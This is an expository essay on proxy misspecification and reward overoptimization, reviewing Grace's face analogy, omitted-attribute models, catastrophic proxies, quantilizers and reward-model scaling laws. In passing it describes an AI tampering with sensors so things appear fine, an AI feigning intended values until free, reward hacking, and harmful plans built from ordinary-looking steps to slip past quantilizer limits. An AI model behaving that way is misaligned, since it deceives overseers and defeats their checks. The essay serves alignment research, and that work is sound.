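### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to the comparison with faces: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." The programs Grace had in mind learn to produce typical faces, but an agent that acts on learned values uses them to score outcomes and looks for the one with the highest score.

These tasks can give very different results. A program could score almost every image correctly but, like the town's proxy with one bad entry, give its highest score to something worthless, such as a picture of static. Similarly, when researchers simply search for an image that activates part of a real image-recognition network as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and strange fine patterns instead of a recognizable object.

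One commenter defended Grace's comparison by pointing out that the face a face-generating program rates as most probable looks normal. A critic answered that the most probable example is not the best one, just as the most typical essay is not the best essay. Defenders of the comparison replied that modern image generators make good pictures without searching for the highest score from a separate judge, so future AI systems might not work like the maximizer Soares had in mind.

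Grace is right that learned models of complicated things don't usually leave out a major feature, so the three minds described in 2009 are poor predictions of what training produces. But a model's ability to produce good typical faces doesn't show that its scores would stay accurate for the unusual outcomes a powerful optimizer would find.

Ege Erdil pointed out another difference. People recognize faces almost perfectly, so their judgments are a reliable standard for training. People are much worse at recognizing good plans or good worlds, so a system that learns from their judgments will learn what looks good to them.

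Other critics of Grace accept that a proxy with small errors everywhere is safe, but they expect small errors in most places and huge errors in a few. They give the example of an AI that tampers with cameras and other sensors so that everything appears fine. A score trained on human approval might be right in nearly all ordinary situations and still rate this one highly.

Errors that look strange to people may still be tolerable. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) observes that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet may be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar images. He suggests that an AI with alien motivations might be similar. But he says it seems extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations to stop an AI smarter than people from seeking power over them.

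Wentworth replied to Grace's 2019 essay that nobody had defined the distance she was talking about. Two descriptions of value that seem close together to a person might be far apart in a neural network's representation, or the reverse. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning suitable distances, and that richer data would give vision systems roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect the same to hold for values, and he doubted that anyone could check whether it did.

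Shah and Wentworth turned out to be asking different questions. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted something people could verify beforehand. Wentworth compared the problem to building the largest bridge in the world, where an engineer wouldn't rely on the record of smaller bridges without also simulating the new one.

Some commenters thought the comparison with faces missed the point, because a very capable AI will understand human values but may not care about them. Grace raises a similar possibility, that training could produce an AI which pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own. She accepts that d could then be unacceptably large. But that AI's values wouldn't be close to the intended ones, so the danger doesn't depend on whether value is fragile.

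### What each side has to show

Those who expect a near miss to be ruinous need to answer Grace's request for an example. Sensor tampering is a partial answer, since a system could plausibly learn a score that rates it wrongly. They also need to show that realistic training leaves at least one such outcome badly overrated, that the AI would find that outcome and be able to bring it about, and that people wouldn't step in first. Cases where someone deletes a component of value by hand don't show any of this, and neither do formal models that assume the component is missing.

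Those who expect a near miss to be acceptable could support that view by showing that the learned values don't badly underrate the best available outcome or badly overrate any other, including outcomes unlike anything in the training data. Samples of typical behavior can't establish this, however good they look. If it were true, the 2ε bound would limit the loss however hard the AI searched.

They could also argue that the AI won't search hard enough to find the worst errors, or that people will correct its values faster than its influence grows. Grace considers the second point an empirical question, and in 2019 she hadn't seen much analysis of it.

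## Models in which a small error ruins the outcome

Whether losing one component of value ruins the future depends partly on how the components combine. Suppose there are ten components, each scored from 0 to 1. If total value is their sum, a future with one component at 0 and the rest at 1 is worth 9 out of a possible 10. If total value is their product, any future with one component at 0 is worth 0, however good the other nine are. In his example of a future that nobody experiences, Yudkowsky treats consciousness as a factor in a product, so its absence makes the whole future worthless.

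Losing one part leaves a sum mostly intact, like the phone book in the previous section with one number missing, but it ruins a product, just as losing one digit makes a phone number useless.

So a sum looks safe. But this calculation assumes that the missing component falls no lower than 0.

### Omitted attributes and shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a world with several attributes that people want more of. The attributes all draw on shared resources, so no state can have a lot of everything. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designers name only some of the attributes, and the agent maximizes a proxy that increases with those.

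If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were not, the agent could lower it slightly without reducing its proxy score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

One example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the levels of these four attributes. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The best state has every attribute at 5, for a total utility of 20.

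Suppose the designers name only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. The agent ends with those two at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1. If revenue and engagement started at 2 and the other two at 6, the total would start at 16. It could rise to about 19.5 while the agent used up spare capacity, then fall to 14.1 as the agent took resources from diversity and well-being.

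Losing 30 percent of the best total is bad but not ruinous. The loss can be far larger if the floor is lower, as a smaller example from Neth helps show. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64, but the agent maximizes happiness alone. Neth sets the floor for beauty at 0, and the other rows of the table show the results for lower floors.

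| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

When the floor drops from 0 to −100, the agent gives up 100 points of beauty to gain 0.07 points of happiness, because its objective doesn't include beauty. True utility is still a sum, but a sum limits the damage only if each component has a lower limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the agent will push utility below any given level if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough, provided that the states that are both achievable with the available resources and above that level form a closed and bounded region. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world either requires too many resources or makes the world too bad. Diminishing returns guarantee this if utility and resource use both add up across attributes, the resources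 needed to raise an attribute never become negligible, and the utility gained per unit of resources keeps falling toward zero as each attribute grows. Additive value is therefore one of the standard cases in which the agent can do unlimited harm.

More bits about happiness would not help this agent. The most valuable bits are the ones that include beauty in the proxy at all, even with the wrong weight. If the proxy were x + y/2, which gives beauty half its true weight, the agent would choose about 3.74 for happiness and 2.74 for beauty, for a total of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible.

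### What the model leaves out

Neth points out that the floors might not be low. With the floor for beauty at 0, an agent that starts with happiness and beauty both at 3 lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, the same agent raises it from 4 to 4.25. We can't tell from the theorem about low floors which case we are in.

The boundedness condition also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth considers rescaling x + y to between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. The rankings don't change, and maximizing happiness alone still does the same kind of harm, but the condition no longer holds.

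Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were at the start. For example, a university department might be better off now than it would be with any number of insignificant papers. If the department rewards only the number of papers, and its members optimize hard enough, it will do worse than it would with no target.

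The model covers only proxies that omit attributes, but Neth describes two other kinds. One includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights, perhaps counting them equally because nobody knows the right weights. The other measures something people don't care about, such as a step count, because it usually goes along with something they do care about, such as health.

Another objection is that the agent in the model can set each attribute separately, limited only by resources. Real agents choose actions, and one action usually changes many things together. A city that wants more people to cycle might build protected paths, which also make the streets quieter and safer for children. The more attributes a proxy includes, the harder it becomes to raise all of them while ruining the ones it omits, though a more capable agent may find a way. Trade-offs are unavoidable in the model because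 every attribute requires resources. This is an assumption of the model, and the result that follows from it doesn't establish how often it is true.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first requires the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. The second has people keep updating the proxy. At each step, they name the attribute where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least, and the agent trades one against the other while holding the rest fixed. Under the paper's assumptions, this process reaches the best state. With four attributes, picking the pair takes about 2.6 bits per update, plus the bits needed to describe the trade-off.

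Neth objects that people would have to know how much every attribute matters in every state, and that they use proxies because they don't know this. He suggests the more modest approach of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. That still depends on people noticing in time, and the harm may be delayed or hard to see.

### A means mistaken for an end

These examples assume that designers forget something. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an error that can come from the training method itself. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste of vegetables, or may dislike it but want to stay healthy. An assistant that sees only the choice can wrongly conclude that a person who eats vegetables for their health wants them for their own sake.

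In one model, an agent waits in a common state until it gets a chance to move on. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. If the goal's reward is 100 and the average wait is 98 steps, a full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 5 for being in the intermediate state, because people are pleased to see the agent there. The agent can stay in that state indefinitely and earn 5 per step on the proxy, while going through the cycle earns only 1.05. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this effect when the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

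Any proxy reward above about 1.01 for the intermediate state would be enough to ruin the outcome here. That is an error of just over 2, which is small compared with the goal's value of 100 but large compared with the 0.99 per step that the best policy earns on average. The result is consistent with the 2ε bound, which allows a loss of about 4 per step, while the actual loss is about 2.

Reward learning can produce this error because people often compare short clips of behavior by how promising the final situation looks, while a common training method assumes they are judging only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and there is enough data comparing enough of the states, the learned reward is the future value people expect from each state, plus a constant. They also show that an agent trained on such a reward gets stuck in the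 intermediate state, as long as the goal's reward isn't too small.

Their theorem about slight confusion applies only to this three-state world, but they expect similar problems wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and unpleasant but promising ones are easy to stay in. The missing information may be tiny. In the three-state world, one bit specifying that the agent should leave the intermediate state would fix its behavior.

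### One wrong entry

Cross and colleagues ask whether a test before deployment can rule out every ruinous proxy. In their models, researchers train an agent until its value function, the proxy, passes a test of similarity to the true one. The agent then optimizes the world with increasing power, concentrating on the states it scores highest. A proxy is catastrophic if this process drives expected true value to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and optimization method. The paper also defines partial catastrophes, in which true value ends at or below some chosen level.

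In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, each with a true value between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states that the proxy can score wrongly. If people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when the permitted share is at least 1/|X|, which means the test allows at least one wrongly scored state.

One example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Two trains are approaching, and they crash if both turn.

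| Switches | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but an agent that maximizes it crashes the trains. An error limit below one in four would exclude this proxy, along with every other proxy that has any error. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so excluding a proxy that is wrong about only one of them would require a limit below one in a million.

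The test does not reduce the number of bits needed. If each true value is one of ten levels, none of them perfect, an exact table of values takes about 13 bits for the junction and about 3.5 million for the railway with 20 switches. Any tolerance loose enough to shorten the description by this measure also allows a catastrophe. Naming the best setting takes only 2 bits for the junction and 20 for the railway.

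The requirement is looser when people rate some states at 1, because a catastrophic proxy must then rate every one of these perfect states below 1 as well as overrate the worst state. If people use at least three different values, the permitted share of wrong entries can be anything below (number of perfect states + 1)/|X|. For example, if the values of 1,000 states are spread evenly over eleven levels from 0 to 1, about 91 states are perfect and the test can permit 91 wrong entries. An exact table takes about 3,460 bits, and this tolerance reduces that to about 2,700.

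Part of this improvement comes from the strict definition of a catastrophe. If a proxy gives the worst state a score of 1 and leaves the perfect states' scores unchanged, the worst state ties with the perfect ones. This proxy doesn't count as catastrophic, because optimizing it could end in a perfect state, but an agent that broke the tie the wrong way would still end in the worst one.

### A thin spike

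Cross and colleagues get a stronger result for a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Each value function is continuous and reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. A proxy passes the test if, at a state drawn at random from some distribution, the probability that it is off by more than α is less than β. For every true value function, some catastrophic proxy passes, however small α and β are.

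The proof constructs one:

1. Start with the true value function and trim its highest and lowest values slightly, by less than α.
2. At a state with a true value of 0, add a narrow spike that rises to 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a narrow spike down to 0, so that the proxy covers the full range.
4. Make both spikes so thin that a random test state falls inside one with probability less than β.

The only state with a proxy score of 1 is now one of the worst states. An optimizer strong enough to find the highest score will choose that state. If the spikes take up a billionth of the test distribution, a million random checks have about a 99.9 percent chance of missing them. Checking the worst state directly doesn't help much, because the spike can be right next to it, where the true value is barely above 0.

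This is consistent with the 2ε bound. At the tip of the spike, the proxy is 1 and the true value is 0, so the largest error is the whole scale and the bound guarantees nothing. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, acknowledges that a limit on the largest error would exclude the worst proxies, but argues that guaranteeing such a limit isn't feasible because a change in one tiny region can greatly alter the largest error.

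So no number of bits is enough if the designers use them to meet this test. A different distortion measure can give a finite number. Suppose the designers know that neither the true value function nor the proxy ever changes by more than 10 per unit of distance. In a one-dimensional world of length 1, a tall spike must then be fairly wide. If random states are drawn uniformly, an α of 0.01 and a β of 0.001 keep the largest error below 0.03 and the regret at most 0.06.

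This protection weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. In a ten-dimensional world with the same limit on steepness, a spike from 0 to 1 can fit into less than a trillionth of the space, so β would have to be smaller than that fraction.

### The right attributes with the wrong trade-offs

The third model in Cross and colleagues' paper covers one of the kinds of proxy that Neth found missing. The agent cares about every attribute that people do, and wants more of each, but it may trade them off differently. Any such agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another.

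Cross and colleagues prove that, if there are limits on what is possible, every point on the frontier is the unique optimum of some proxy of this kind. Optimizing the worst-case proxy therefore leads to the point on the frontier that people like least. In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under one permitted proxy, it serves as many meals as it can and leaves customers with no satisfaction at all.

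That outcome may be terrible, but it isn't the worst possible, since fewer meals with no satisfaction would be worse. A complete catastrophe requires a state on the frontier such that no other possible state is at least as bad in every respect. The paper describes this condition as unnatural, along with the opposite extreme, where every proxy of this kind does well. That happens, for example, when one state is best in every respect, so the agent needs no bits about trade-offs.

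The loss from a wrong trade-off depends on the shape of the frontier. In their example, the true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 10, the agent puts everything into b and gets a true value of 10 out of a possible 20. If instead their squares can add up to at most 100, it gets 17.9 out of a possible 22.4, a loss of only 20 percent.

On that curved frontier, a few bits about the trade-off are enough to keep the loss small. The relative weight of a and b corresponds to a direction between 0 and 90 degrees. One bit is enough to specify which half of that range the direction is in. If the agent aims for the middle of that half, it is off by at most 22.5 degrees and loses less than 8 percent. Two bits keep the loss below 2 percent, and three keep it below half a percent. These figures assume that value is a weighted sum. Ruling out the worst proxies for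 the restaurant may take more bits, because they can have more complicated trade-offs.

### Existence and probability

The results from Cross and colleagues all concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists, not how likely training is to produce one. The researchers say the proxy with the spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

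Estimating the probability that a proxy ruins the outcome would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Machine learning tends to favor simple functions, so one option is to treat simpler proxies as more likely. But a proxy's simplicity, like its Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the programming language used to describe it. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of any given proxy as large or small as one likes. An estimate would therefore have to start from the biases of an actual training method.

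Simulations can give probabilities, but only for the worlds they simulate. In one simulation, true utility depends on five quantities through a randomly chosen formula with 1,024 coefficients. A person ranks 20 example states with slight errors, and an agent fits a formula to the ranking. The agent then picks the state its formula rates highest from 1,000 new ones. Over 100 runs, the chosen state was among the best 100 by true utility about a quarter of the time, and among the worst 200 about as often. A random pick would be among the worst 200 a fifth of the time, and 100 runs are too few to show that the agent picked such states more often than chance.

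A ranking of 20 states carries at most 61 bits, or about 0.06 bits per coefficient. The agent in this simulation had so little information that the error in its proxy was hardly small.

### A household budget

A model of a household that shops through an agent makes it possible to calculate the loss from any error in the weights. The household buys several goods, and good j has a weight pⱼ. The weights add up to 1. Utility is

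u = Σ pⱼ log₂ xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the amount of good j. Doubling the amount of one good adds its weight to the total, so doubling everything adds exactly 1.

The best plan is to spend a share pⱼ of the budget on each good. If the agent believes that the weights are qⱼ, it spends those shares instead, and

regret = Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/qⱼ).

This is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the true weights and the estimated ones. In information theory, it is the average number of extra bits per symbol that someone uses after designing a code for the probabilities q when the real ones are p. (If the true weights add up to some other number C, the regret is C times as large.)

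Suppose the true weights are 1/2 for food, 1/4 for rent and 1/4 for medicine, and the agent mixes up food and rent. The regret is

1/2 × log₂ 2 + 1/4 × log₂(1/2) + 1/4 × log₂ 1 = 1/2 − 1/4 + 0 = 1/4.

Since doubling the budget adds 1, a regret of r does as much harm as multiplying the budget by 2⁻ʳ, so a regret of 1/4 does as much harm as losing 16 percent of the budget.

Suppose there are ten goods, each with a true weight of 0.1. The agent underrates one and divides the remaining weight equally among the other nine.

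| Estimated weight of one good | Regret | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 31% |
| 0.000001 | 1.52 | 65% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

This utility function is the logarithm of a product in which each amount is raised to the power of its weight. So when components multiply, leaving one out is ruinous, but the agent can get a component's weight badly wrong and still do fairly well. Halving the weight of one good costs the household the equivalent of 2 percent of its budget. For small errors, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, as it was for the features of the town's plan.

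Large errors in many weights at once can also make the agent's top choice a poor one. In simulations of this model, an agent ranked 1,000 possible budgets using weights with random errors. When the weights were typically off by a factor of about 3, higher-ranked budgets were better on average, all the way to the top. When they were typically off by a factor of about 20, average quality peaked around the 95th percentile of the ranking and fell sharply above that.

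A designer can guard against a weight of zero without knowing which weights are wrong. Suppose the agent spends 90 percent of the budget according to its estimates and divides the other 10 percent equally among the ten goods. At worst, this costs the household a tenth of its budget compared with following the estimates fully. Every good gets at least 1 percent, and the loss in the table's last row falls from 100 percent to 13 percent. But the agent can divide the reserve only among goods on its list. If nobody listed medicine, the agent buys none, and the regret is infinite however large the budget is.

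## How harder optimization raises the required precision

In the household simulations with large errors, the budgets the agent ranked near the 95th percentile were better on average than those it ranked at the very top, so a less selective agent with the same flawed weights would have served the household better. The precision a proxy needs therefore depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly the agent selects for high scores.

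### Counting selection in bits

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to vary optimization pressure. The agent draws n options at random from a base distribution, scores them with the proxy, and takes the highest-scoring one. Choosing an option from the top half of the base distribution takes one bit of selection, the top quarter takes two, and the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q). The best of n options is usually near the top 1/n, so best-of-n provides roughly log₂ n bits.

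The table shows what happens when the agent considers n plans chosen at random from the 1,000 whose true values run in even steps from 0 to 10. The proxy scores every plan correctly except the worst, which it scores at 11.

| Plans considered | Bits of selection | Chance of choosing the worst plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4% | 8.0 |
| 32 | 5 | 3.2% | 9.4 |
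| 256 | 8 | 26% | 7.4 |
| 512 | 9 | 51% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 0 |

At five bits of optimization, the proxy does nearly as well as the true value function, which would give 9.7, but at ten bits it gives the worst possible result. The proxy has the same single error in every row, but an agent that considers only a few plans rarely comes across it.

Cross and colleagues construct proxies that lead to catastrophe in the limit of infinite optimizing power, but this result doesn't show how much power an agent can have before the harm begins.

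### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it optimizes. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it ranks actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Taylor proved an upper bound on the harm this can do.

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the action's cost, the amount by which the proxy overrates it.

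1. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base distribution. The quantilizer drops all the others and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to one.
2. No action is now more than 1/q times as likely as it was before.
3. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it is at most 1/q times the average cost under γ.

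The proxy with one bad entry reaches this limit exactly. Its average loss over the 1,000 plans is 0.011. An agent that picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans has a q of 1/100, so the limit on its expected loss is 0.011 × 100, or 1.1. The agent has a one in ten chance of choosing the bad plan, which has a loss of 11, so its expected loss is also 1.1. If the errors were unrelated to the scores, selection wouldn't raise the expected loss.

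Suppose the designers want ten bits of selection (q = 1/1,024) and an expected cost of at most 0.01. To guarantee this, they need an average cost under the base distribution of at most 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001. Each further bit of selection halves this limit.

The number of bits this adds to the specification depends on how the loss in value grows with the error in the weights. If the loss is proportional to the error, halving the loss takes one more bit per weight. Ten bits of selection can require ten halvings, or 100 more bits for ten weights. If the loss is proportional to the square of the error, as it was for the features of the town's plan, each halving takes only half a bit per weight.

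The required precision can also stop growing. If a plan's value is a weighted sum of ten features between 0 and 1, knowing each weight to within 0.0005 keeps every score within 0.005 of its true value. The 2ε bound then limits regret to 0.01 under any amount of selection.

### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers proxies that also underrate some actions, which makes some costs negative. Underrating some actions can cancel out overrating others, so the average error looks harmless. If the proxy can underrate an action by up to c, the guarantee weakens by (1/q − 1) × c. At ten bits of selection and a c of 0.01, that is more than 10 points. If c has no limit, only an agent that copies the base distribution keeps any guarantee. Designers can avoid the problem if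 they can measure overrating separately.

The bound also covers only one decision, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top half at each of 20 steps uses one bit of optimization per step, but it can make a particular sequence of 20 actions about a million times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent could therefore carry out a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking steps.

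Finally, someone has to supply a base distribution that is safe on average and estimate its expected cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such a distribution would come from. It also describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk rises "until (possibly sudden) failure." The table of plans shows how that could happen, because the average proxy score increases with each row and a designer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

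Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned over and fell. Maximizers did badly on the true objective in all three tasks, and quantilizers beat them each time. Picking from the top 1 percent of human demonstrations worked much better than plain imitation for the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task of the three with a theoretical guarantee.

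### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value function and called its scores "gold." They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 percent of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score as optimization increased.

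They measured pressure by the KL divergence from the original language model, the same quantity that gave the household's regret. Here it is the average number of bits by which the optimized model makes its own responses more probable than the original model did. For best-of-n, it is log₂ n minus up to 1.44 bits, because the best of n responses often falls a little outside the top 1/n. For the best of 60,000 responses, it is 14.4 bits.

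The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

α describes how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). Halving β doubles the peak score and quadruples the divergence at which the peak occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

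Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced the decline. Larger language models gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by divergence. Changes to a model that are unrelated to reward can add bits of divergence, while a small change in the right place can alter its behavior a great deal.

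Later work found similar curves for training methods that adjust a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these curves too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. In this study, the gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses.

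Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the values of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and are independent of each other. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent knows nothing about the rest, so it can't do better than to find the best of those 2M. If K is the divergence allowed, in natural units of 1.44 bits, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, then

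average gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Selection stops helping once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), and each further bit of useful selection requires about twice as many comparisons. That is far more demanding than specifying each of ten weights to one more bit. The model requires so much because learning about one response gives the agent no information about the others, whereas a weight applies to every plan.

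To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0 percent, and M itself explained 57 percent. The data for that proxy hardly separate the two logarithmic formulas, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The fit stayed at about 95 percent even when noise changed a third of the labels. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the formula's ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

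### Rare but enormous errors

Random noise alone can't explain why gold scores fall. Suppose a proxy is the sum of the true value and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then harder selection always raises the true value on average, by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

The result changes if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly. The paper proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, an agent can reach any level of true value by optimizing the proxy under a weak enough KL penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy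 score while being no better than the original model.

For example, suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. If an agent produces them once in a thousand responses, its average proxy score rises by at least 1, but its KL divergence is about 0.02 bits. It could get the same increase by producing errors above a million once in a million responses, with a KL divergence of about 0.00004 bits. If the errors followed a bell curve, raising the average by one standard deviation would require a KL divergence of at least 0.72 bits.

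A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer because KL divergence is an average, so a very rare response can become enormously more likely without exceeding the limit. A quantilizer with 0.02 bits of selection can't raise the probability of any response by more than about 1.4 percent.

"Catastrophic" also has a milder meaning here than in the models of Cross and colleagues. It means that optimization doesn't improve on the original model, not that it leads to the worst possible state.

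Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail real reward models have by using Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a language model. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have required about 19 bits of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors.

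If the tails are light, the decline in Gao and colleagues' gold scores needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on true value. They give an example in which the proxy makes errors only on mediocre responses, and these errors are light-tailed and average zero. A response with an extremely high proxy score is then almost always a mediocre one with a large error, so strong selection produces responses of average quality.

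### The angle between two reward functions

True value can also fall without any noise, because an agent reaches the limits of what is possible. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function then corresponds to a direction, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then along the face.

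The earlier example of a wrong trade-off works the same way. The true value is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a and b can add up to at most 10. An agent that starts from zero increases b twice as fast as a. When it reaches the limit, a is 3.3 and b is 6.7, for a true value of 13.3. It can then raise the proxy only by replacing a with b. It does so until a is zero, which adds 3.3 to the proxy and takes 3.3 from the true value.

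The angle between these two functions is 37 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if designers know the angle is at most θ, they can avoid any such decline by stopping when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. The sine of 37 degrees is 0.6, so the threshold in the example is 60 percent of the steepest gain. The gain drops to 32 percent of the steepest when the agent reaches the limit, so the agent should stop there.

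The agent could safely continue if the proxy were more accurate, with an angle below 18.4 degrees in this example. One bit about the trade-off narrows the angle to within 22.5 degrees, so the agent would still have to stop at the limit. Two bits narrow it to within 11.25 degrees, and the agent could then optimize the proxy fully without lowering true value along the way.

Karwowski and colleagues also trained agents in small random worlds, using proxies that mixed the true reward function with a random one in different proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, but that figure depends on the worlds they sampled and isn't an estimate for real AI systems. Their stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but the reward forgone averaged between 10 and 44 percent, depending on the world. The rule stops optimization as soon as reward would begin to fall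 under *any* reward function within the angle, even if it would keep rising under the true one. The rule also fails if designers underestimate the angle.

### Low training error and high regret

Designers usually don't know the angle or the tails, only how often the proxy is wrong on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret for a given data distribution, but that no fixed error is low enough for every realistic distribution. The average error can be small even when the error on an option that is rare in the data is huge.

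The kind of error that training reduces also matters. In one small simulation, researchers trained a neural network to match a true utility function at 50 sampled points, then searched for inputs that the network scored highly. These inputs had lower true utility than randomly drawn inputs with the same proxy score. When the researchers trained the network to match the true function's slopes instead of its values, the inputs they found had higher true utility than the random ones.

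*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of reward models with the quality of what they select or train. It evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by having them choose one correct response out of four. Accuracy predicted results well in best-of-n sampling. It was less reliable for reinforcement learning, where the highest-scoring reward model didn't necessarily produce the best language model. Results could be much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different model families.

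*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before judging. On one benchmark, their accuracy correlated at only 0.366 with the performance of the language models trained on their judgments. A score that also checked whether the reasons were sound correlated at 0.947. The accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 percent, which makes any relationship hard to detect, but the reasons clearly carried information that accuracy missed. A reward model that judges correctly for unsound reasons will probably make mistakes when training produces new kinds of responses.

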